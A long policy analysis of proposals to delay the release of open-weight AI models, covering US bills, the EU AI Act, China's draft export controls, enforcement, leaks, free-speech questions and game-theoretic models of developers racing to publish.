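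In April 2024 Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed mandatory review by a federal body that would license the most powerful models before release. Licences would be tiered, so a developer could get one to publish a low-risk model openly, while a riskier model might go only to vetted customers. Özcan and colleagues later proposed a very similar tiered scheme. The senators' plan has no fixed delay, so the wait would last as long as the licensing body took to decide. A developer refused an open licence would have to keep the weights private.

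The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would create a testing programme at the Department of Energy. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations would have to take part before deploying them or face penalties of at least $1 million a day. The bill would not cover the flaw-finding model in the earlier example, which was trained with 4 × 10²⁵ calculations. Congress had not passed any such requirement.

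The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposes in *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* that Congress grant antitrust protection to laboratories that commit to releasing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passes an independent risk evaluation. The paper notes that leading laboratories want this protection so that they can cooperate against security threats, including the theft and copying of their models. The proposal combines a pre-release review with something like a fixed delay, because developers would publish models somewhat behind their best. The Institute admits that the models would have to be strong enough to beat Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and no threat to the firms' intellectual property, and that the range meeting all these conditions may be narrow. The commitments would also bind only firms that chose to accept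 the protection.

State laws require developers to disclose information about their models but do not require them to delay release. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to large developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. These developers must publish a safety framework, and must publish a report on each new model before or at the same time as they release it.

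Two states nearly adopted a stronger rule. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, which would have forbidden developers to release a large model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. New York's legislature passed a similar prohibition in its RAISE Act in 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act only after legislators agreed to changes that brought it close to California's disclosure law. Either prohibition could have kept the flaw-finding model's weights private until hospitals were better protected, if the model was large enough to be covered. Neither set a length for the delay, and the developer would have made the first judgement of the risk.

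### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act is the strictest of these laws on open weights, but it doesn't give regulators a fixed period to examine a model. It has applied to general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, since August 2025. Developers that publish such a model under a free and open licence are exempt from some of the paperwork. They lose that exemption if the model carries "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A developer can argue that its model is an exception.

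The European threshold is a tenth of California's. The flaw-finding model would cross it, and the largest Chinese models apparently would too, since Epoch AI estimates that they used roughly 2 × 10²⁵ calculations.

A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that a model will reach it. According to the Act's introductory text, early notice is especially important for models that developers plan to release openly, because compliance may be harder to ensure after release. Notification doesn't start a waiting period, and the developer doesn't need permission to release the model. It must test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

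The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, sets out how developers can meet these duties. A developer that signs it agrees to:

- analyse the model's risks, with tests that try to draw out what realistic misusers could achieve
- decide whether the risks are acceptable by criteria it has set in advance, and go ahead only if they are
- bring in independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions
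- give the Commission's AI Office a safety report by the time the model goes on the market.

This work can delay a release. The Code's examples of safety measures that a developer might choose include a closed deployment period, in which the developer keeps the weights private at first and gradually widens hosted access. This period is optional, and a signatory that judges its model safe to publish on the first day can do so.

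The Code lets a developer submit its full safety report up to 15 business days after a model's launch, provided the AI Office accepts that the developer is acting in good faith and receives a shorter version without undue delay. This is a sensible concession for a hosted model, but with an open model, regulators could receive the main evidence three weeks after the weights became public.

Hosted access counts as putting a model on the market, so the duties begin when a developer opens its servers to European customers. A developer that publishes the weights a month later has to reconsider its assessment, because monitoring and filters no longer protect the model. The Code sets no separate period for doing this. Mistral released Large 4's weights 23 days after its hosted launch, an interval set by neither the Act nor the Code.

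The Code also exempts signatories from its security measures against theft for any model less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download. This is reasonable, because a thief would gain little. Signatories must still assess the risk of releasing the model.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying with the Act. Mistral, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, and Meta refused. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

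A recall doesn't remove copies of the weights that people have already saved, so the Commission has the most power over an open model before publication. At that stage, however, the developer relies largely on its own judgement. The fines may still make developers careful, since a company that expects the Commission to read its safety report later has a reason to postpone a release it can't defend.

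### China's draft export controls

The American framework tests only closed models. China's proposed export controls are nearly the opposite, because they would cover the transfer of model weights abroad but not hosted access. The commerce and science ministries published the draft on 16 October 2026 and took comments until 15 November. It would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to a catalogue of technologies that Chinese companies are barred from exporting or need a licence to export.

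The ministry's answers to reporters, in ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), describe two entries on hacking. Nobody could export AI that generates and mutates malicious code, and exporting AI that helps find software flaws would require a licence. A Chinese laboratory with the flaw-finding model would have to work out which entry applies, because a model that can find a flaw can often write the attack as well. The ministry promises that most entries have specific technical limits and that products made with the technologies fall outside the controls, which leaves room to argue over whether the controls cover a general model with some hacking skill.

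The draft also covers the weights and core technology of leading models in general. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), an analysis of the draft, a model needs a licence if it meets any one of three conditions:

- Training took at least 10²⁶ calculations. No released Chinese model was thought to have reached this by 20 October.
- The model has at least 2 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up its weights. Four Chinese models did, including Kimi K3.
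- It ranks among the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, safety or number of requests.

The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) adds that the controls would apply to models trained on "important data", a legal category for information whose leak might endanger national security or public safety. If a model also had to meet that condition, the draft would cover fewer models than ChinaTalk's account suggests. ChinaTalk also warns that developers could build models with just under 2 trillion parameters, and that rankings differ between testing bodies.

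For open release, however, the draft would replace review with automatic licences, which the ministry promises to developers that open-source AI technology. The ministry describes these licences as *即报即出*, meaning roughly that exports can go out as soon as the exporter reports them. The controls would not cover technology already in the public domain. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), based partly on Reuters reporting, notes that access through apps, websites and programming interfaces is also excluded. The draft therefore contains no waiting period for most open models. For technology on the prohibited list, publication abroad would break the rules however long the developer had waited.

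One part of the announcement is already binding. From 16 October until the final catalogue takes effect, companies have to register certain transfers of the listed technologies before making them, including selling a technology abroad, licensing it for use abroad and passing control of it to a foreign owner. ChinaTalk thinks that a question on the registration form about exports without a contract may refer to open-sourcing, and companies seem to have read it that way. ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* cites a 22 October report, from a social media account run by China's state broadcaster, that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed their open-source releases and overseas licensing. Registration therefore delayed them by six days at most. The broadcaster had an interest in showing that the system ran smoothly, but a long delay would have been hard to hide.

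The draft may have hurried some releases. ChinaTalk points out that developers had an incentive to publish their largest models before the rule became final, since it would not cover weights that were already public. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, eleven days before the consultation closed. But the company had left almost the same gap between offering hosted access and releasing the weights for K3 in July, so the draft probably didn't determine the date. Any government that announces a future waiting period would create the same incentive, but could reduce it by applying the rule to models already finished at the time of the announcement.

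China already reviews some AI before release, largely for content such as political speech. Rules in force since August 2023 require companies to pass a security assessment and file their algorithms before offering the public in China a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The rules do not cover developers that publish model weights without running a service for the Chinese public.

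According to AsiaOne, Reuters reported in July 2026 that Chinese authorities had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting overseas access to the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Such a limit could keep weights private indefinitely. The October draft is much milder towards open release, which may mean that the companies' arguments had some effect. According to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, the ministry says the controls are meant to encourage open-source development.

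Chinese companies have become more cautious without being ordered to wait. In *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, Ding and Anderson reported in November that Tencent reduced the hacking functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it, and that Alibaba launched the newest version of its flagship model, Qwen, without the weights. They link these decisions to the draft, but part of the change began earlier. Z.ai reviewed GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before publishing the model's weights in August, two months before the ministries acted. Moonshot launched the filtered K3.1 Pro only a week after the draft appeared, so it must have planned the filtering earlier.

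Alibaba's decision is harder to interpret because it may have had a commercial motive. Qwen is one of the most downloaded families of open models, but Alibaba can charge for a flagship more easily if customers can use it only through the company's servers. The October draft would have granted an automatic licence to publish the weights unless the model fell under the ban on malicious code. If Alibaba was worried about that ban, it could remove the model's hacking skill, as Tencent did, and publish the weights later.

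## Enforcing a delay on files that anyone can copy

If a government requires the laboratory with the flaw-finding model to keep its weights private for 90 days, somebody has to enforce that requirement. dri.es' *Responsibility follows control*, a blog post about AI rules, suggests aiming each rule at whoever controls the relevant decision. Until publication, the laboratory and a few of its suppliers control whether the public gets the weights. Anyone who downloads the file after that has their own copy, and no regulator can find all of these people.

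### From training to download

| Who could enforce the delay | When | What they could do | How people could get around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Before publication | Keep the weights private | Moving abroad, or an employee's leak |
| Its cloud provider | During training and storage | Report the training run or close the account | A private data centre or a foreign provider |
| Hosting sites | At publication and after | Refuse or delete the files | Another site, or BitTorrent |
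| Companies that serve open models | After publication | Refuse to run the model for customers | Running it on their own or rented machines |
| Users | After publication | Not use the model | Ignoring the rule |

The developer is the easiest party to hold to a delay, because it is identifiable, has staff and money, and nobody else can publish the file until the developer releases it. But the regulator needs advance notice, because after the release it can only punish the developer, and a fine does not help the hospitals. The bill by Hawley and Blumenthal sets a minimum penalty of $1 million a day. At that rate, a developer that published on day 30 of a 90-day wait would owe $60 million for the remaining days, which a company worth tens of billions of dollars might be willing to pay. Requiring two weeks' notice would give the regulator time to ask a court to stop the release.

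A laboratory that rents its computers also depends on a cloud provider, which can see that a customer is running thousands of chips for weeks, but not necessarily what it is training. American rules issued in January 2025 directed these providers to ask whether a customer meant to export the trained model (Trade Compliance Resource Hub, *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion*, 2025). The government never enforced these rules, and an earlier proposal to make cloud companies report on foreign customers never took effect.

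Cloud providers can more easily notice a model that may be subject to a waiting period than stop its release. Copying the 5.6 terabytes of Kimi K3.1 Pro over a 10-gigabit connection would take about 75 minutes, so a provider that closed the account the next morning would be too late to stop the copying.

Hosting sites could refuse or delete a model's files until the wait ends, but a site can't tell from a file whether the model's developer has to wait. The regulator would have to send each site a list, which would contain only the models the regulator knew about.

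Companies that run open models for paying customers matter most when a model is too large for most people to run themselves. A government could forbid them to serve the flaw-finding model until the 90 days are over, or require them to monitor its users as the laboratory would have done. Either rule would restore some of the protection of hosted access, but would do nothing about a model that fits on one chip or a foreign company that ignored the order.

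Hospitals and banks would follow a rule against using the model, because they employ lawyers and worry about fines. Criminals who break into hospital networks are already committing a crime, so another law would hardly deter them.

### Export controls and published files

U.S. export controls, which the Commerce Department enforces, already restrict sending goods, software and technical knowledge abroad. In June 2026 the department used them against Anthropic's closed models, so they might look like a ready-made way to delay the release of an open one.

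The obstacle is that export controls exempt published material. *§ 734.7 Published*, in the government's online eCFR, defines this as unclassified technology or software that the public can get without restrictions on passing it on, and its examples include "posting on the Internet on sites available to the public". Once the laboratory's weights are on Hugging Face, the controls would normally no longer cover them.

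The exemption may also cover the act of publishing. *15 C.F.R. Supplement No. 1 to Part 734*, an older piece of official guidance, gives the example of a researcher who wants to send a paper on a controlled subject to a foreign journal. The researcher needs no licence, because the rules do not cover technology "made public by the transaction in question". The laboratory could argue that uploading its weights to a public site is the same kind of transaction. A separate exemption in the Code of Federal Regulations (2023) covers software that comes from fundamental research and is intended for publication, though a commercial model might not qualify.

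Oddly, Commerce could restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because Anthropic kept them on its own servers, while a developer that openly released an equally capable model would have a good argument that it needed no permission.

Commerce restricted Anthropic through an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence. In ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, former State Department official Chris McGuire said the letter also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, because giving them controlled technology can count as an export. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reported that nothing about the episode appeared in the Federal Register, where the government publishes its rules. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reported that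 the customer claims the order exceeds the government's powers under the statute. If the customer wins, officials would have even less basis for sending such a letter to an open developer.

The government did once write a control specifically for model weights. The rules of January 2025 covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations, but WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) pointed out that they exempted any model that counted as published. Whether an open-weight model qualified depended on its licence, and a licence that stopped people from passing the file on might have left the model subject to the control. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rules, and a new rule removed the weight control on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

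The Commerce Department could close the gap for published files by writing a new control, as it has for two other kinds of file. Some encryption software stays under export control after publication, and so do files that a machine can use directly to make a gun. The encryption exception now requires little of developers. The Linux Foundation advises open-source projects that they may need to take one additional step if they use non-standard cryptography. An exception that kept weights private for 90 days would burden developers much more and give them more reason to fight it in court.

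In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Lawfare, 2026), Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open weights, but "only at the right chokepoints". Because published files are exempt, the most useful chokepoints probably come before release. Chips are the clearest one, because the government can control who gets them and they can't be copied like a file.

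The November 2026 rule tightens that control. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides companies headquartered in China with more than roughly the computing power of 760 Nvidia H100 chips. At 40% of their theoretical speed, those chips would need about two years to perform the 2 × 10²⁵ calculations that Epoch AI estimates for training the largest Chinese models. A Chinese laboratory could therefore still rent enough chips to run or adapt a model, but would struggle to train a leading one this way.

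Suppliers have to check where the computing goes. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says the government expects them to keep records of a data centre's customer checks and to treat missing information as a warning sign. The rule may not survive a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that Commerce used to advise that providing computing power was a service outside export controls, and that it had backed a bill to give it the authority to control it.

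Even a rule that survived would affect how quickly a foreign laboratory could build its next model, but not the models it had already trained. Export controls also do little about misuse at home, as Just Security points out. For example, an American gang could use a model to attack an American hospital without exporting anything.

### Is a required wait a restraint on speech?

A prior restraint is a government order that stops someone from publishing, rather than a penalty imposed afterwards. American courts presume that prior restraints violate the First Amendment's protection of speech, and the government has to meet a very high standard to justify one. If weights are speech, a law that makes a laboratory wait 90 days to publish them is probably a prior restraint, even though it is temporary.

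The nearest precedent is the US government's treatment of strong encryption as a weapon in the early 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a Berkeley student, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it online. According to SAN, a news outlet, the rules required him to register as an arms dealer and get a licence first.

Bernstein sued, and a federal judge ruled that code is speech. In November 1996 President Clinton moved most commercial encryption to a less restrictive list. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court ruled that the limits on publishing were unconstitutional, but the court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case. The government loosened the rules again before the court could decide, and the case later ended on procedural grounds.

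Bernstein produced a trial judge's ruling that code is speech but no final decision from an appeals court, so people who cite it as proof that the government can't restrict code are claiming too much. The case did show that a lawsuit can push a government to loosen its rules before a final defeat in court. It concerned a program that people could read, so it did not address a file containing trillions of numbers.

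Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, thinks that difference is decisive. Programmers use source code to express ideas to each other, while weights mainly instruct a machine. Another Lawfare article, defending a possible bill, argues that a limit on transmitting weights concerns what they do, not what they express, and that courts have repeatedly upheld such limits even on source code. A more cautious Lawfare article agrees that governments can regulate AI systems but warns lawmakers to specify which part they are regulating, because American free-speech protections could defeat a careless law.

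The case against protecting weights as speech seems stronger, though not conclusive. Hardly anybody reads weights as they would read Snuffle. But researchers do learn from them, as in the work on how refusals operate inside a model, and a developer might publish weights partly to let others check its scientific claims. A court could give that purpose some protection and still allow a short delay. The government's case would be much weaker if the delay also covered the paper describing the model or the code used to train it, so a careful law would restrict only the weights.

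The customer's lawsuit over the June order won't settle this, because it makes no First Amendment argument.

### A licence with free-speech protections

*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) accepts that nobody knows whether weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections regardless. This is sensible because those protections would give the system a better chance of surviving if a court later decides that weights are speech, and would give developers a fairer process even if the court decides that they aren't.

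When the government licenses speech, the usual protections are clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. For the flaw-finding model, they might look like this:

- The law names the test and the threshold in advance, such as completing 10 of 20 simulated break-ins, and doesn't leave officials to decide what "unreasonable risk" means.
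- The reviewer has 30 days, and the laboratory may publish if it hears nothing by then.
- The laboratory can challenge a refusal and get a ruling within weeks.
- The government has to show that the release would be dangerous, so the laboratory doesn't have to prove that it would be safe.

If Krueger is right that current tests can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe, a laboratory that had to prove safety could never release a model. The 30-day limit is riskier for hospitals, because an understaffed reviewer could let a dangerous model through by missing the deadline. A government that accepts such a limit has to pay for enough testers to meet it.

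Under these protections, a fixed delay for every model above a threshold would be much easier to justify than withholding weights until society's defences are ready, which has neither an end date nor a clear standard. A fixed delay also leaves officials little room to favour one developer. The First Amendment limits only the government, so a developer can still choose to wait and a hosting site can still refuse a file.

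### What a ban would involve

*Where the Weight Lies* (Meyers, Tridgell and Sharma, 2026) examines what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether anyone could implement it, and how it would affect digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it relies on. The answers depend on which actors the ban covers.

A ban on publishing would be effective against domestic developers, who have the most to lose by disobeying. A ban on hosting would make the files harder to find. A ban on use would mostly affect organisations that follow the rules, and officials would need to inspect private computers to enforce it against anyone else. Requiring hosting sites to check who downloads a file would be milder, but Just Security argues that such checks destroy the core of open access.

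The effect on sovereignty could be severe. At the G7 summit in June 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron warned of the damage if the United States could "turn off the switch" on AI from one day to the next. A hospital that runs a downloaded model doesn't face that risk. A ban would remove this protection, while a 90-day wait would only postpone it.

Some American officials have suggested restricting Chinese open models in retaliation for distillation of American ones. Tech Policy Press calls a ban on open models a terrible idea, but says their developers should still reduce foreseeable risks. The blog post on control and responsibility similarly supports blocking a release only with extraordinary evidence, and only when product safeguards and usage rules could not prevent a serious danger in time. That standard is reasonable for a permanent ban but seems too strict for a short wait.

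### When a foreign laboratory publishes on day 30

If American law made a laboratory wait 90 days, a Chinese laboratory could publish an equally capable model on day 30. Something close to this happened in June 2026, when a Lawfare article reported that Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 the day after the United States restricted Anthropic's models, and had advertised the model as available without borders. Z.ai must have trained GLM-5.2 well before the restriction, which could therefore have affected only the release's timing and marketing.

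Before day 30, only China's government could have stopped the release directly. In *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke interprets Beijing's proposed export controls as a sign that it could stop the flow of open models, although it isn't doing so now. American chip controls might have slowed the model's training, but by day 30 they are too late.

The American government can still punish the foreign laboratory. After Kimi K3 came out, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and Entity List designations could be "on the table", according to Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026). The Entity List names foreign companies that American firms often need a licence to supply. A listing would make it harder for the laboratory to buy American chips and software, but wouldn't delete the copies of its model that people had already downloaded.

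Bessent's threat also concerned alleged copying of American models. A laboratory that trained its own model on legal chips and published it from China would not have broken the American waiting rule, which doesn't apply to it. Officials would need another reason to punish it, or would have to admit they were punishing it for publishing. If the laboratory also offered the model in Europe, it would have duties under the AI Act, but those would not remove the copies people had already downloaded either.

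The government has more power over American companies that handle the foreign model. It could order Hugging Face, which is based in New York, to take the files down, but people could still get them from ModelScope, Alibaba's hosting site, or from each other. It could forbid American cloud companies to serve the model. If the model is as large as Kimi K3, that would be an obstacle to people without their own hardware, but a foreign provider could serve it instead. The government could also forbid hospitals to use the model. National Law Review warns that businesses using Chinese models already face legal risks under export controls.

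The domestic laboratory must still wait. On day 31, an American hospital might be unable to use either model, while a gang with enough computing power could use the Chinese one. The government could avoid this by leaving the foreign model available to hospitals and letting the domestic laboratory offer hosted access to its own. It could also send defenders any fixes the chosen partners had finished in the first 30 days. Whether the laboratory should then be free to publish its model depends on the terms of the wait, including how they treat competitors.

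### Leaks and theft

Even without a rival, a waiting period can also fail if someone leaks the withheld weights. In 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but within about a week other people were sharing the weights through BitTorrent. In January 2024 a Mistral model appeared on Hugging Face without the company's permission. Chief executive Arthur Mensch said that an employee of an early customer had leaked it and that the copy was watermarked.

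A watermark is a set of small changes to the weights that don't affect how the model works. If the laboratory gives each recipient a differently marked copy, it can trace a leak to its source, unless the leaker has altered the file enough to erase the mark. Watermarking can deter leaks but can't undo them. Giving defenders hosted access is better because they never have the file.

The risk of a leak grows quickly with the number of copies. Suppose the laboratory gives the file to 20 defenders, and each has a 1% chance of leaking it in any three months. The chance of at least one leak in that time is about 18%, and with 100 defenders it is about 63%. If adversaries could use a leaked copy at once, Commey's formula would treat leaks from the 20 defenders as an extra route to the model. With Commey's slower adversaries, the defenders' chance of finishing first within a one-year window would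 fall from 0.70 to 0.58.

The person who leaks a model should face a penalty, probably for breach of contract or theft of trade secrets. The laboratory should also face a penalty if it was careless. Otherwise a company that wanted to publish early could let an employee "leak" the weights and claim that it had kept its promise. A fair rule might excuse a laboratory that followed a published security standard and reported the leak at once.

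Theft by an outsider is harder to detect, because a thief may use the model quietly. The size of the file makes copying it a little easier to notice. Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up 1.4 terabytes when compressed, so copying it at 100 megabits a second would take about 31 hours. A laboratory that watches for unusually large transfers from its servers has a good chance of noticing that, though a patient thief could take the file in small pieces over months. A criminal gang might be prosecuted, but a foreign intelligence service probably wouldn't be, so prevention matters more than punishment. The laboratory should also have to tell the regulator about a theft within a day or so, because the defenders need to know that their head start may be over.

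### Partial releases and disguised copies

A developer might try to follow the letter of a waiting rule while giving people most of the model. It could publish the model as it was before the last stage of training, along with the data needed to complete that stage. It could publish a compressed copy and say that the rule covered only the original. Or it could publish a small file of changes that turns an older open model into the new one.

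The regulator would miss all of these if it looked only for the finished file. It should test whatever an outsider could build from the published pieces, using the same worst-case fine-tuning as it would for a full release. The law could treat publishing the pieces as releasing the model if someone could turn them into a model above the threshold for less than a set sum, such as $100,000. That figure is only illustrative, and a regulator would need to choose one low enough to leave ordinary research alone. A developer that broke this rule by mistake should pay a smaller fine than one that published the pieces with instructions for assembling them.

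Someone could also deliberately disguise the withheld model by renaming it, retraining it slightly and uploading it from an anonymous account. A hosting site can compare uploads with a digital fingerprint of the original file, but changing a single number in the weights produces a different fingerprint. Comparing the weights themselves works better, because a lightly retrained copy's weights stay close to the original's. The site or the regulator would need access to the withheld weights to do this, which would create another copy that could be stolen. The laboratory could instead run the comparison on its own machines while an inspector watches.

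A distilled copy is the hardest to catch because its weights are entirely new. Investigators would have to compare the two models' answers and look for unusual shared mistakes. But models trained on similar data, or on each other's public output, can resemble each other without any wrongdoing. A regulator would probably need other evidence, such as payment records or messages between the developer and the account that uploaded the copy. If it found that the developer was behind the upload, it should impose at least the full penalty for publishing early, since a lighter one would encourage developers to release disguised copies.

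## Keeping a delay in place when competitors release

While a developer's models trail the best closed ones, as Moonshot's did in 2026, it gives up nothing by promising to wait. The promise becomes hard to keep when the developer has finished a dangerous model that customers want and a rival is about to publish a similar one.

The mathematical models of release timing do not cover a competitor's release during a delay. Commey assumes that the laboratory can commit to the policy and date it announces, and the game by Landolt and colleagues includes a laboratory, an attacker and a defender but no rival developer. A fine could hold a developer to its announced date, but only in countries whose governments can collect it.

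### Why each developer gains by publishing first

Suppose the laboratory with the flaw-finding model has one rival, and both have just finished equally good models that they plan to publish. Each can publish today or wait 90 days while defenders fix hospital software. The following numbers are invented, in arbitrary units of profit:

- The people who will use these models are worth 8 to the two developers together. If both publish on the same day, each gets 4. If one publishes 90 days before the other, it gets 7 and the later one gets 1.
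- If either model comes out early, attackers do 20 units of damage before the fixes are ready. Each developer feels 2 of those units, through lawsuits, lost trust and stricter rules. A second early release adds no damage, because attackers already have an equal model.

| | Rival waits 90 days | Rival publishes at once |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory waits 90 days | Laboratory 4, rival 4 | Laboratory −1, rival 5 |
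| Laboratory publishes at once | Laboratory 5, rival −1 | Laboratory 2, rival 2 |

If the rival waits, the laboratory earns 5 by publishing and 4 by waiting. If the rival publishes, the laboratory earns 2 by publishing and loses 1 by waiting. The laboratory does better by publishing either way, and so does the rival. So both publish and earn 2 each, although each would have earned 4 if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

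Commey describes a private laboratory as maximising its profit minus the share of the harm it bears, which is 10% in this example. If that share rose above 15%, perhaps because courts held developers liable, the laboratory would earn less than 4 by publishing first, so it would wait if the rival did. But if the rival published, the laboratory would still do better to follow at once, because the damage would happen anyway. Even with greater liability, then, a developer that expects its rival to publish has a reason to publish too.

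The split of 7 to 1 assumes that users quickly move to whichever model they can download, and there is some evidence that they do. *How to Beat China and Make AI Safe*, an opinion article in Hindustan Times, says that after Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June, developers who lost access turned to GLM-5.2, which passed Anthropic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, at one-sixth of the price. Rogin and Frankel's *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI* puts the Chinese share of OpenRouter's traffic at close to 60%, almost three times the share in January. But Fable 5 was a closed model that was withdrawn overnight, so its users had a stronger reason to leave than users waiting for a promised open release.

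The first developer to release also gains less because users switch models quickly. GLM-5.2 led the open models for about a month before Moonshot announced K3, which scored 57 to GLM-5.2's 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, a composite of about a dozen tests. A developer that waits and then publishes a better model can win users back, though users who have built products on another model are probably slower to leave it. The Manhattan Institute reports that people have made 151,448 derivative models from Alibaba's Qwen on Hugging Face, 2.6 times the total for Meta's models.

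### When repeated dealings sustain waiting

Developers release several models a year, so a developer that releases one early can expect its rival to do the same next time. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), a study of how sharing future profits might make AI races safer, notes that players monitor, reward and punish one another in some earlier game-theory models of these races. The threat of retaliation can keep both sides waiting if they care enough about later releases.

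Suppose both developers wait in every round until one publishes early, after which both publish early in all later rounds. Let w be the weight a developer gives to the next round compared with the present one. If it always waits, it earns

4 + 4w + 4w² + … = 4/(1 − w)

If it publishes first, it earns 5 now and 2 in every later round:

5 + 2w + 2w² + … = 5 + 2w/(1 − w)

Waiting is at least as good when 4 ≥ 5(1 − w) + 2w, which simplifies to w ≥ 1/3.

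The weight w falls if the developer is impatient or doubts that it will face the same rival again. Suppose it sees an 80% chance of another round and values profits in that round at 90% of today's. Then w is 0.72, and it waits. If the AI model were so good that the first to publish would earn 10 instead of 5, the developer would wait only if w were at least 0.75, so it would publish. A company about to sell shares to the public, or one that expects its next model to settle the contest, may also find it more profitable to publish than to wait.

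More rivals also make waiting harder to sustain. If four developers shared the same 8 units, each would earn only 2 by waiting, while the first to publish would still earn 5. The required weight rises from 1/3 to 0.6. Two large developers might keep waiting, but a dozen with different owners and governments probably wouldn't.

The punishment would also harm hospitals and others outside the dispute between the two companies, because it means publishing dangerous models without giving defenders time. The developers could agree to punish for a single round and then return to waiting, which does less damage but requires a weight of at least 1/2.

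An open release is easy to detect because anyone can download the model. It is much harder to know whether the developer should have delayed it. The developer can say that the model fell below the danger threshold, and a rival without the same tests can't tell an honest mistake from cheating.

### A rival four months behind

Waiting is hardest when equally capable developers finish on the same day. Suppose instead that a laboratory finishes its model on 1 January, four months ahead of its closest open rival, and promises to wait six months before releasing it. The rival publishes an equally capable model on 1 May, so anyone can download one two months before the laboratory publishes its own on 1 July.

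A developer that waits longer than its lead over other open developers loses users and protects few people in the extra time. For example, a laboratory might finish a model on 1 January and plan to release it openly after six months, only for a competitor to release a comparable open model on 1 May. Defenders gain almost nothing from the last two months of the wait, and the laboratory loses the users it would have won by being first. With a three-month wait, it would have published on 1 April, a month before the competitor.

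A developer with a long lead loses least by waiting, and its wait protects hospitals most. If the nearest rival were a year behind, a 90-day wait would give defenders the full 90 days, and the developer would lose little of its position. With a rival only a week behind, defenders would get a week, and the developer could lose most of its users.

A developer's lead over its competitors is hard to estimate. Open models trail closed ones by four months on average, according to Epoch AI, but the gap between open developers may be much shorter. Three days after Moonshot unveiled K3, Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max, which it described as second only to Fable 5, according to the Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese*. Both companies promised open weights. These were launches of hosted models, and the ranking was Alibaba's own claim, so the dates don't prove that the two models were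 equal or that their weights would have come out three days apart. But they do suggest that a developer planning a 90-day wait shouldn't count on keeping its lead for that long.

The number of rivals matters as much as their speed. Suppose each rival independently has a one-in-four chance of publishing an equally capable model during a laboratory's 90-day wait. The chance that no rival does so is 75% with one rival and about 32% with four.

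Publishing first may win a developer users, but it may also help competitors catch up, because they can study and build on the release. The Manhattan Institute notes that some of the largest American open releases of 2026 were built on Chinese models. Commey points to a game-theoretic model by Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel in which developers choose how open to be during the research and development race. In Commey's own analysis, the laboratory decides only after it has finished building. The earlier decision is closer to the situation of Moonshot or Meta, whose release policies affect which models they build next, who builds on them and how fast rivals improve. A payoff table for one finished model can't include those effects, which could make going first either more or less attractive.

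### Whether one country's delay stops only the careful

A national rule can stop domestic developers from racing each other, but it doesn't bind foreign ones. Lambert (2026), in *6 months to live for open models*, makes this the main objection to an American ban or delay. Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects AI, expected the US government to ban or indefinitely delay open models clearly stronger than GLM-5.2. If China did not do the same, malicious users could still easily download such a model, while law-abiding American companies would go without. Lambert argues that only a global agreement could cap the capability of open models, and thinks one is a long way off.

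Lambert also thinks a review threshold would rise more slowly for open models than for closed ones, partly because closed models are easier to secure and partly because their makers lobby more effectively. Hosted access is less safe than its defenders suggest. While Anthropic was still limiting Mythos to a small private test, a group on the chat service Discord gained access without permission. Intruders who get in this way can use a restricted model even if nobody publishes its weights.

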